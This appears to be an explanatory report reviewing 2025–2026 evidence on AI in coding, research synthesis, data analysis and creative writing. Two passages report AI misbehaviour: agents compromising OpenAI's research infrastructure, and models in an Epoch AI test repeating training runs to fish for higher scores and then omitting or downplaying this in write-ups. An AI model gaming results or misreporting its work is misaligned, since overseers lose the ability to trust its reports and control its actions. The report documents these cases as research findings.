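But a task can be open-ended in two ways. It may have no single right answer, like a slide deck or a letter to a client. GDPval is full of such tasks, and although its graders considered style, structure and relevance as well as accuracy, by 2026 GPT-5.5 rarely lost. In the MIT study, answers to management tasks were usable about as often as answers to computing tasks. A task may also be open-ended because nobody has specified what a good result would contain, so the worker has to decide which question to ask or which finding matters. Most of the failures at Epoch were of this kind, as was GPT-5's difficulty with shortened requests. This evidence is much thinner, since it comes from one experiment with a 2025 model and a small set of tasks at one institute.

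How well AI checks its own work depends partly on how people set it up. The Center for AI Safety found that its agents were too optimistic about their own work and that adding a separate critic improved the results. Epoch gave each model a single attempt without help, so its tests don't show how much an employee's comments on a first draft would have raised the scores.

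## What is left for people when AI writes the code?

People still decide what software to build, correct coding agents on long tasks and answer for the software when it fails. They also review a good deal of code, though AI now does some of the reviewing. The 2023 ratings implied that language models would speed programmers up. Programming had the strongest positive coefficient of any skill in those ratings, so it is the best skill for testing that prediction. A careful experiment in 2025 found that AI slowed programmers down, but the evidence has since moved towards the prediction.

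### The 2025 trial

METR, which also produced the 2025 task-length results mentioned above, ran the experiment. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 open-source developers, who listed 246 real tasks from mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Every developer worked both with and without it, so a difference in skill between two groups could not explain the result. When they could use AI, the developers mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude models of the time.

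Tasks took the developers 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

The slowdown applied to people who knew their code so well that an assistant could tell them little, and to tools that are now nearly two years old. The gap between what those people believed and what was measured remains more relevant, because it is a reason to distrust any estimate of AI's benefits based on asking its users.

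### Why METR could not simply repeat it

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), AI now cut the original developers' time by 18 per cent (confidence interval for the change in time: −38 to +9 per cent) and the new recruits' by 4 per cent (−15 to +9). Both intervals include zero, so these data alone do not establish a speed-up.

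METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most were missing from the experiment. Some developers refused to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment even harder. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting anything that would take 20 hours without AI but two with it. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take ten hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 92, a saving of 16 per cent. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the measured saving is zero.

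Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's own estimates. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. Speed can rise more than value because AI also speeds up low-value work. For example, a researcher may have it build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but matters little to the project. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked at the public work of two people who had claimed gains of at least tenfold and was confident that both had overstated them.

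In a newer study design, all participants use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compares two AI models, so it doesn't estimate the gain over working without AI. It also used a single task with a clear numerical goal, the kind that suits AI best.

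### How long a task can AI finish alone?

METR's time horizon measures what a model can do without a person's help. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and have the model attempt the same tasks. The values below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses 228 tasks.

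| Model | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

The last row means that Claude Opus 4.5 has an even chance of completing a task that takes an experienced person about five hours and twenty minutes. The model itself may need far less time, and its chances are better on shorter tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, which followed in February 2026, reached 719 minutes, just under twelve hours, according to Dubach's review of the evidence on coding tools. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days.

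METR's measure is running out of hard tasks. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

Long horizons on benchmarks do not carry over directly to everyday work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help. These tasks are much shorter than the twelve-hour benchmark horizon of Opus 4.6. The gap is wider when the required success rate is 80 per cent. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated from benchmark scores that the best models of September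 2026 could do 26.7-hour tasks at that rate. This was 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own research work, which works out at about 12 minutes. When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the ratio fell to 33.

The exact ratio is doubtful because Naam's benchmark figure is an extrapolation, and nobody may have been able to complete some of the real requests. The direction of the difference is still plausible, because METR needs tasks that a program can score as success or failure, and Naam argues that this selects for clearly defined work.

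### Deciding what to build and specifying it

A time horizon treats making software as a single task, but it involves several steps, and AI has advanced much further in some than in others. Deciding what to do seems to be the step where AI does the least. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August agents did 3.1 working days of effort for every day of human labour in its research organisation. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text those agents produced. That is weak evidence by itself, since a plan takes fewer words than a program, but OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

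Coding agents have changed who can act on a decision. OpenAI found that more than a quarter of the work people in business roles did with Codex, its coding agent, was engineering or coding. Someone in finance who wants a small tool can now describe it to an agent instead of a programmer.

AI still depends on a good enough description of the problem. When the problem is already clear in words, AI can often turn it into a formal specification, a precise logical statement of what the program must do. In a study that ScienceToStartup summarises, Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8 per cent of the problems in the CLEVER benchmark. A stricter automatic test, which compares the specification with a reference answer, accepted 81.3 per cent. The benchmark supplies the problems, so it doesn't test whether AI can find out what a client wants.

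On real projects, people do much of that work while the task is under way. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The figure does not show whether people were supplying a missing requirement or fixing a mistake.

### Writing the code

Agents write a growing share of the world's code, though the share varies between codebases. In early 2026, Claude Code alone wrote about 4 per cent of all changes submitted to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, according to METR. Anthropic reports that the proportion of GitHub projects with any coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

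AI laboratories use AI coding tools most heavily. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long each accepted change in OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken an experienced engineer working without AI. On a small but growing fraction of contributors' days, the estimates added up to more than 24 hours of work. If the estimates are right, no engineer could have done that much in a day without AI, but they are models' guesses at human effort. OpenAI itself warns that the amount of code is easy to count but hard to interpret.

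AI does not write all code well. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on whether a model's training was going as it should, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models (inference). The agents were better at some of the checking than at some of the writing, so these figures do not fit a simple division in which AI writes code and people check it.

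### Testing and reviewing

*Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) describes estimates by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang that AI increased the number of lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of releases. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes the same pattern. Review is a likely bottleneck, because somebody has to check the additional code before it is released. But comparing lines of code with releases cannot show whether work is waiting for reviewers, testers or a decision about what to ship, and some of the extra lines may be padding.

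Programmers complain about checking AI's work. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, as Dubach reports, 66 per cent of respondents named answers that were almost right as their top frustration, and 46 per cent did not trust AI's output. Code that is almost right can take more work to review than code that plainly fails, because a quick reading can miss the error. These are opinions about 2025 tools, and they don't show how many defects reviewers missed.

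Writing is also a smaller part of the job than outsiders may suppose. Dubach cites monitoring of 250,000 developers, whose median member coded for 52 minutes a day, about 11 per cent of a 40-hour week. If *p* is the share of working time that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster it makes that part, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If writing code takes 11 per cent of working time (*p* = 0.11) and AI makes it ten times faster (*s* = 10), the whole job goes only 1.11 times as fast. Instant coding would raise this to 1.12. Large gains therefore require AI to help with the other 89 per cent. The 11 per cent is a median, and individuals differ. Junior programmers may spend more of their week writing code, which matters for who gets hired.

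AI already seems to be helping with the rest. A team from METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

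### Maintaining software and answering for it

Coding agents are well suited to maintenance when they can test the new program against the old one. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026) describes eight projects in which scientists used coding agents to modernise ageing research software. The Decoder reports that in one of them, Claude Code and Codex moved about 10,000 lines of an immunology program from one machine-learning framework to another, taking turns as developer and reviewer. The agents could not judge whether the science in the programs was right, and testing against the old code cannot settle that either. OpenAI chose the projects for a report about what agents can do, so the results are probably better than is typical.

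Agents also do more of the everyday troubleshooting. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer questions in one of the company's main internal support channels, and one team has stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with failing experiments.

People have to deal with the failures that agents cause. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and suspended one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Agents could no doubt help trace such a fault, but the company remains responsible for it, however capable agents become, because an agent cannot be sued or dismissed.

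### Proofs in place of reviews

Reviewers look for mistakes by reading code, whereas formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every permitted input. Formal verification has been too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

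In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They started from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which uses small test programs to feed libraries huge numbers of varied inputs and detect crashes. Such testing can only show that the inputs tried were safe. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 of these test programs that no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. It also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and had to patch some libraries before it could complete the proofs.

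At 1,000 lines an hour, a full-time reader would need about 90 years to get through the proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). Nobody has to read them, because a proof checker rejects any step that does not follow, and the checker is a small program that people can verify once and reuse. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that this makes proofs an ideal job for language models, since an invented step does no harm if the checker rejects it. Kleppmann would trust AI-written code that came with a proof more than handwritten code.

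This undermines the claim that reviewing code will remain a human job, at least for properties that people can state exactly. "Does not crash" is the easiest such property because it means the same thing for every program, so nobody had to work out what each library was for. An image library could meet that requirement and still show every picture upside down. The guarantees also hold only for a mathematical model of a particular processor and operating system, so someone must judge whether the model matches the machines in use.

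Kleppmann expects the specification to become the difficult part, where a person has to ask whether AI proved the property that mattered. The CLEVER results suggest that AI can already write many specifications once somebody has described the problem. Neither CLEVER nor the library proofs tested whether AI can notice that the description itself is wrong.

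## Can AI compile research and analyse evidence without a person?

AI can now do most of the work of compiling research, and its accuracy on well-defined calculations matches that of experts. It does much worse when it has to decide what evidence would settle an open question, or what to do when the first results are disappointing. A single request can involve all of this. For example, a manager who asks whether a drug works wants somebody to find and summarise the studies, analyse their data, and decide what to compare and what the result means.

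### Finding sources

Language models are good at finding one obscure fact on the web. OpenAI's BrowseComp test asks questions whose answers are short and easy to check but hard to find. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered 84.4 per cent of them correctly in April 2026 and its Pro version 90.1 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.9 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 79.3 per cent.

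A BrowseComp search ends when the model finds the answer, but someone reviewing research has to find every relevant study without knowing how many there are. The strictest form of this work is the systematic review, which is common in medicine. Researchers decide in advance which studies count, screen the titles and abstracts that a database search returns, and extract data from the studies that pass. Many of these reviews take over a year.

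*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao et al., 2025) introduces otto-SR, a system that uses language models to carry out these reviews, and compares it with the usual method, in which two people do each step.

| | otto-SR | Two human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies kept in screening (sensitivity) | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant studies rejected in screening (specificity) | 97.9% | 98.1% |
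| Accuracy of data extraction | 93.1% | 79.7% |

Suppose a search returns 2,000 records, of which 50 are relevant. At these rates, otto-SR would keep 48 of the relevant records and the human reviewers would keep 41. Otto-SR would also keep 41 irrelevant records, and the reviewers 37. Its developers used it to reproduce and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, a leading publisher of medical reviews, in two days. They estimate that this would have taken people about 12 work-years. The developers were testing their own system, but it used modest models. UBC Wiki lists GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction, both from early 2025.

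Other screening tests point the same way, though their scores depend on how the comparison is made. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, the best AI set-up found every relevant record in a sample of 800, while the best human found 77.5 per cent. The researchers also used that sample to choose among models and prompts, which tends to inflate the top score. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* takes people's decisions as the standard, which can make a model look worse than it is. GPT-4o kept as few as 58 per cent of the records that human reviewers had accepted from the title and abstract, yet it kept every study that those reviewers included after reading the full text. Most of its apparent misses were studies that people later rejected too.

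The choice of model also matters. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* tested three older models on screening records for five reviews. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each found at least 90 per cent of the eligible studies at the first stage, while Qwen 2.5 found between 77 and 89 per cent.

A research agent can also cite sources that don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web links in reports by ten models and agents. It counted a link as invented if it failed and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. Between 3 and 13 per cent of links met this definition, though a few may have been real pages that the archive missed. The two "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7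 per cent of their links, compared with 4.8 per cent for models with ordinary web search. But most of the agents' invented links came from Google's, which invented 13.3 per cent of its links, while OpenAI's invented 3.5 per cent.

This fault is easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that tests links and let them correct their own answers. Broken links fell below 1 per cent for all three. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the same program but kept proposing links that it had already flagged as bad.

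### Summarising sources

Results are less consistent for data extraction than for screening. Otto-SR was 93.1 per cent accurate, but a different system in *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* reached only 75.3 per cent on five new trials without human help. It was more accurate on text, such as drug names and study designs, than on numbers. Human extraction is also an imperfect standard. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* compared human-checked extraction by Claude with extraction without AI in six live reviews, and the two methods agreed on 77.2 per cent of 9,341 items.

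AI agents sometimes cite real sources that do not support their claims, which is a harder problem than invented sources because a program that tests links would not catch it. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, checked 4,863 citations that agents gave when answering biomedical questions. Only 0.7 per cent did not lead to a source, but 15.9 per cent of the rest pointed to a paper that did not support the claim. One model gave a roughly correct figure for how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, but cited an eye study that never mentions vaccines. The exact rate is uncertain because a language model judged whether the papers supported the claims, and a second model put the share of unsupported claims at 10.6 per cent.

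*BizSage (2026)*, an audit of research agents that write literature surveys, found that one agent invented only five citations but drew about 40 per cent of its valid ones from unrelated fields.

Jeong also tested how agents summarise evidence on questions that science has not settled. With no correct answer to compare against, a model wrote a checklist for each question. For example, an answer about whether drugs acting on the brain's waste-clearance system could slow Alzheimer's disease had to acknowledge that no such drug had entered a trial for the disease, and must not call any of them proven. If *w* is the weight of an item and *v* is 1 when the answer meets it, 0.5 when it partly does and 0 when it does not, then

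score = sum of (*w* × *v*) / sum of *w*

An answer that meets an item of weight 3, partly meets one of weight 2 and misses one of weight 1 scores (3 + 1 + 0) / 6, or 0.67. Jeong counted a question as solved if the answer scored 0.5 or more. Three leading agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, solved between 29 and 60 per cent of the hardest questions. Jeong chose these questions because three weaker models had all failed them, so the rates would be higher on ordinary questions.

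People could catch these faults by reading the sources, but the published literature suggests that they often don't even check that a source exists. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations (2026)* cites an estimate of about 147,000 invented references across four large collections of papers in 2025. *LLM hallucinations in the wild (2026)* estimates that 78.8 per cent of such references got past the moderators of the preprint archive arXiv, and that 85.3 per cent of those in preprints remained in the published version. Invented references are still a small minority, at 0.39 per cent of references on arXiv and 1.91 per cent on SSRN, an archive used mostly by social scientists.

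Measuring something this rare is error-prone. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors? (2026)* reported that 17 per cent of references in a set of AI surveys were invented. A later version, based on a rereading of the source files, corrected the figure to about 0.14 per cent and attributed the error to the way the first audit had extracted the citations.

### Analysing data

The best-known experiment on analysis with AI is now out of date, but people still cite it as proof that judgement is safe from automation. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a September 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom were randomly given access to GPT-4. On 18 tasks about developing and launching a product, the consultants with AI completed 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked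 25.1 per cent faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40 per cent better. Consultants who started below average gained the most.

The researchers also wrote a business case in which the spreadsheet was misleading unless the consultants read it together with interview notes. About 84 per cent of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with 60 to 71 per cent of those with it, depending on whether they had also been advised on writing prompts. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, explains in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs* that the team had trouble finding a task that people would do better than GPT-4, so they built this one around the model's blind spots. The case therefore can't show how often AI fails at analysis, even for 2023, and is no guide to current models. It is better evidence about the consultants, many of whom accepted a convincing wrong answer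 that they would probably have avoided without AI.

Three years later, AI makes very few mistakes in some of the most technical kinds of analysis. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. Each has an answer that a program can check and nobody can guess, and most would take a world expert about a day or less. One problem requires finding a paper about black holes in five dimensions, adapting its equations to four, and solving the new equations numerically, which took one of that paper's authors about a day.

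GPT-6 Astra, working through OpenAI's Codex with web access and no human hints, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under $3. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, and two open-weight models 27 and 21. The weaker models made errors that an expert would have noticed, such as applying the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Without web access, Astra still solved 46, which suggests it had memorised much of the literature.

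Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when the experts rechecked their own solutions, they found that the mistakes were theirs. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics? (2026)* reports a similar problem in older physics benchmarks, where expert re-grading found faulty evaluations and put the leading models close to full marks. Astra failed only one problem, which asked for the equation that produced a given curve and depended on a loose reading of the question. No other agent solved it either.

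Each agent had only one run, so a repeat might move the scores by a few points. The larger limit is that the experts who supplied the problems had already done three steps that come before the calculation. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist first needs a theory, then a question worth asking of it, and then a way to turn that question into a calculation.

### Choosing the question and interpreting the answer

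Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the stages that a ready-made calculation leaves out. They gave an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so it could not have seen the findings. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of credit to spend on AI models, computing power for experiments, and open access to the web. Each paper's own authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed what the agent wrote as if for a leading conference.

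The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers. The researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to the researchers' own early attempts, the researchers thought, so a lack of ideas does not explain the failures. The agents then dropped these hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data and, when these failed, concluded that no such method could work, which one reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their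 credit unspent.

The agents also got feedback on each draft from a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. They responded by adding caveats and claiming less, but never started again with a different approach.

The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work. Some members of the team disclose that they have publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself without people. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex produced most of the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic limits what the model will do in AI research.

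Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI test with a numerical target. The researchers gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better way of training a model, then compared the results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after the researchers allowed for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

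Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left the repeats out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. In contrast, the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study gave up attractive claims when the data went against them. The two studies used different models and also set different goals. Epoch AI asked for a higher score, which can come from luck, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper that would survive review.

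Newer models that had probably learned the human method in training did better at Epoch AI's task, but none fully matched it, so coming up with the method was only part of the difficulty.

AI can now do some parts of analysis unaided, but not others. Once somebody has set the question and what would count as an answer, AI can usually find the sources and do the calculation. It is unreliable at deciding whether a failed test is a reason to drop an idea or to run a better test, and somebody still needs to check that the sources support its summaries. Epoch AI found much the same weakness in the trials on its own staff's work described earlier.

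There is far less evidence on whether AI can choose the research question. Kirgis and colleagues supplied the questions and Epoch AI supplied the goal, so neither tested this. Chandra and colleagues say that agents lack physicists' "taste" and that, when asked for new problems, the agents dwell on details a person would find dull, but they are reporting their own experience and have not measured this. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, as noted earlier, and the *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body, says the same of AI companies in general. This practice could reflect a preference for human control as much as a limit of the models.

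### Open conjectures in mathematics

The failures in open-ended research are hard to reconcile with AI's results in mathematics that year. AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem that asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The proof, which OpenAI published in September 2026, shows that a solution can break down in finite time. Agents also settled a long-standing conjecture about percolation. If every link in an infinite grid is open with the same probability, the open links form an infinite cluster when that probability is above a certain threshold. The proof shows that no such cluster exists exactly at the threshold, in two or more dimensions. Earlier in the year, an internal version of GPT-5.5 had proved a result about Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network must be before some pattern is certain to appear.

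Scores on set problems rose just as fast. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Fable 5 later reached 88 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

Specialists had tried and failed to prove some of these conjectures for decades, so it is no longer plausible that AI fails at research because it lacks originality. A better explanation starts from the fact that, for a conjecture, mathematicians have already chosen the question, agreed that it matters and stated it exactly. Chandra and colleagues note that some of the people who prompted the agents had no formal training in mathematics. These people did not need it to pass on a question that others had written down.

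A proof checker also makes failure cheap, as it did for the software proofs. If each attempt has a chance *q* of success, independent of the others, and the checker never accepts a wrong proof, then the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, 500 independent attempts would have a 99.3 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may get stuck in the same place every time, but the checker still discards the failures without taking up anyone's time. When the measure is noisy, as it was in Epoch AI's test, repetition makes a false success more likely. If a useless method had a 10 per cent chance of looking like an improvement in any one run, ten runs would have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one false success.

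Checking can't be the whole explanation, because the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had a reviewer that kept rejecting their drafts. But the agents could respond to a rejection by weakening their claims until what remained was true and of little interest, whereas an agent trying to prove a fixed statement can't weaken it.

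## Can AI replace writers, illustrators and designers?

AI can already take over some of the drafting that writers and illustrators do for pay. In blind tests, readers often choose its short passages over those of trained writers. Stock-image customers buy many AI-generated pictures, and freelancers have lost work since these tools arrived. AI is a weaker substitute for designers, since even the best agent failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Creative work also involves setting the brief, coming up with variations, choosing between them and putting one's name to the result, and there is less evidence on these parts.

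### An exposure index for image generators

Because Eloundou and colleagues merged their image label with E2, their ratings can't show how much of an illustrator's exposure comes from image generators and how much from language models. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, describe an index that can separate the two. It measures how closely an AI application is related to the abilities a job needs, and ignores how much time AI would save. They built it in four steps:

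1. They took ten AI applications, including image generation, language modelling, translation and speech recognition.
2. They used a crowdsourced survey to score how closely each application is related to each of O*NET's 52 human abilities, such as oral expression, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness.
3. To measure exposure to one application, they kept its scores and gave the other nine a weight of zero.
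4. They averaged the scores over the abilities each occupation uses, giving more weight to those that O*NET rates as more prevalent and important in that occupation.

If *x* is an ability's relatedness to image generation, *L* its prevalence in the occupation and *I* its importance there, then

exposure = sum of (*x* × *L* × *I*) / sum of (*L* × *I*)

Suppose a job uses only two abilities. Visualisation has a relatedness of 0.8 and a combined weight (*L* × *I*) of 15, while oral expression has a relatedness of 0.2 and a weight of 5. The job's exposure to image generators is (0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5) / 20, or 0.65.

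The same researchers applied the method to image generation and language modelling in *Occupational Heterogeneity in Exposure to Generative AI* (2023). *Occupational Exposure to AI* (Seamans, 2024) lists the occupations that rank highest.

| Rank | Image generation | Language modelling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interior designers | Telemarketers |
| 2 | Architects | University teachers of English |
| 3 | Chemical engineers | University teachers of foreign languages |
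| 4 | Art directors | University teachers of history |
| 5 | Astronomers | University teachers of law |

Commercial and industrial designers rank 9th in exposure to image-generating AI, film and video editors 10th, graphic designers 11th, and multimedia artists and animators 18th. Exposure to both image-generating and language AI also tends to be higher in occupations that rely more on creative abilities, the opposite of what Frey and Osborne assumed in 2013.

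The index is a poor guide to what image generators can do in a particular job. Air traffic controllers rank 15th for images, presumably because they need the same visual and spatial abilities as people who draw, although image generators don't direct aircraft. For language, 14 of the top 20 occupations are university teachers and none are writers, even though writing is one of the main uses of language models. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) adds that the index doesn't measure whether AI complements workers or replaces them, whereas a rating of time saved already includes some judgement about substitution.

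### Drafting

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment on AI and professional writing. Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as press releases and short reports, and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40 per cent less time, and evaluators rated the quality of their work 18 per cent higher. The gap between stronger and weaker writers also narrowed. Because a person still submitted each text, the experiment measured how much AI helped with drafting, not whether it could replace the writer.

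Literary writing is a harder test, and the result depended on who judged it and how the researchers had prepared the model. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers, nearly all of them students or graduates of leading American creative writing programmes, and asked them to imitate one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie, in up to 450 words. AI models did the same task under two conditions. In the first, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same brief as the writers. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned, or further trained, a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages to be imitated.

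Judges then compared a human passage with an AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that was better written or closer to the author's style. The judges were the same 28 expert writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 general readers with college degrees.

The researchers reported the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds that a reader picks the AI passage with the odds that a reader picks the human one. If *p* is the share of choices that went to AI, then

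odds ratio = (*p* / (1 − *p*))²

An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that AI won about 27 per cent of choices. Converted in this way, the results are:

| Share of choices won by AI | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted model, style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned model, quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned model, style | 74% | 80% |

When the AI was only prompted, the two groups disagreed about quality, and the experts strongly preferred the human writing. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI writing, general readers by a wider margin. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) gives slightly different figures for the same 28 experts, who preferred human writing in 82.7 per cent of cases before fine-tuning and AI writing in 62 per cent afterwards. These figures probably count each pair once, by the majority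 of its three expert judges, which would make any preference look stronger.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers and experts also gave different reasons for their choices. General readers mostly praised clarity, organisation and flow, while experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. General readers barely agreed with one another about the quality of the prompted passages, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts scored 0.41, so they shared something of a common standard, and by that standard they preferred the fine-tuned model.

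Fine-tuning seems to have worked by removing the habits that make AI prose recognisable, such as its heavy use of clichés. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the more likely Pangram rated a passage to be AI-written, the less likely experts were to choose it. This effect almost disappeared after fine-tuning, so the experts' earlier rejection of AI writing was partly a reaction to the default style of general-purpose assistants.

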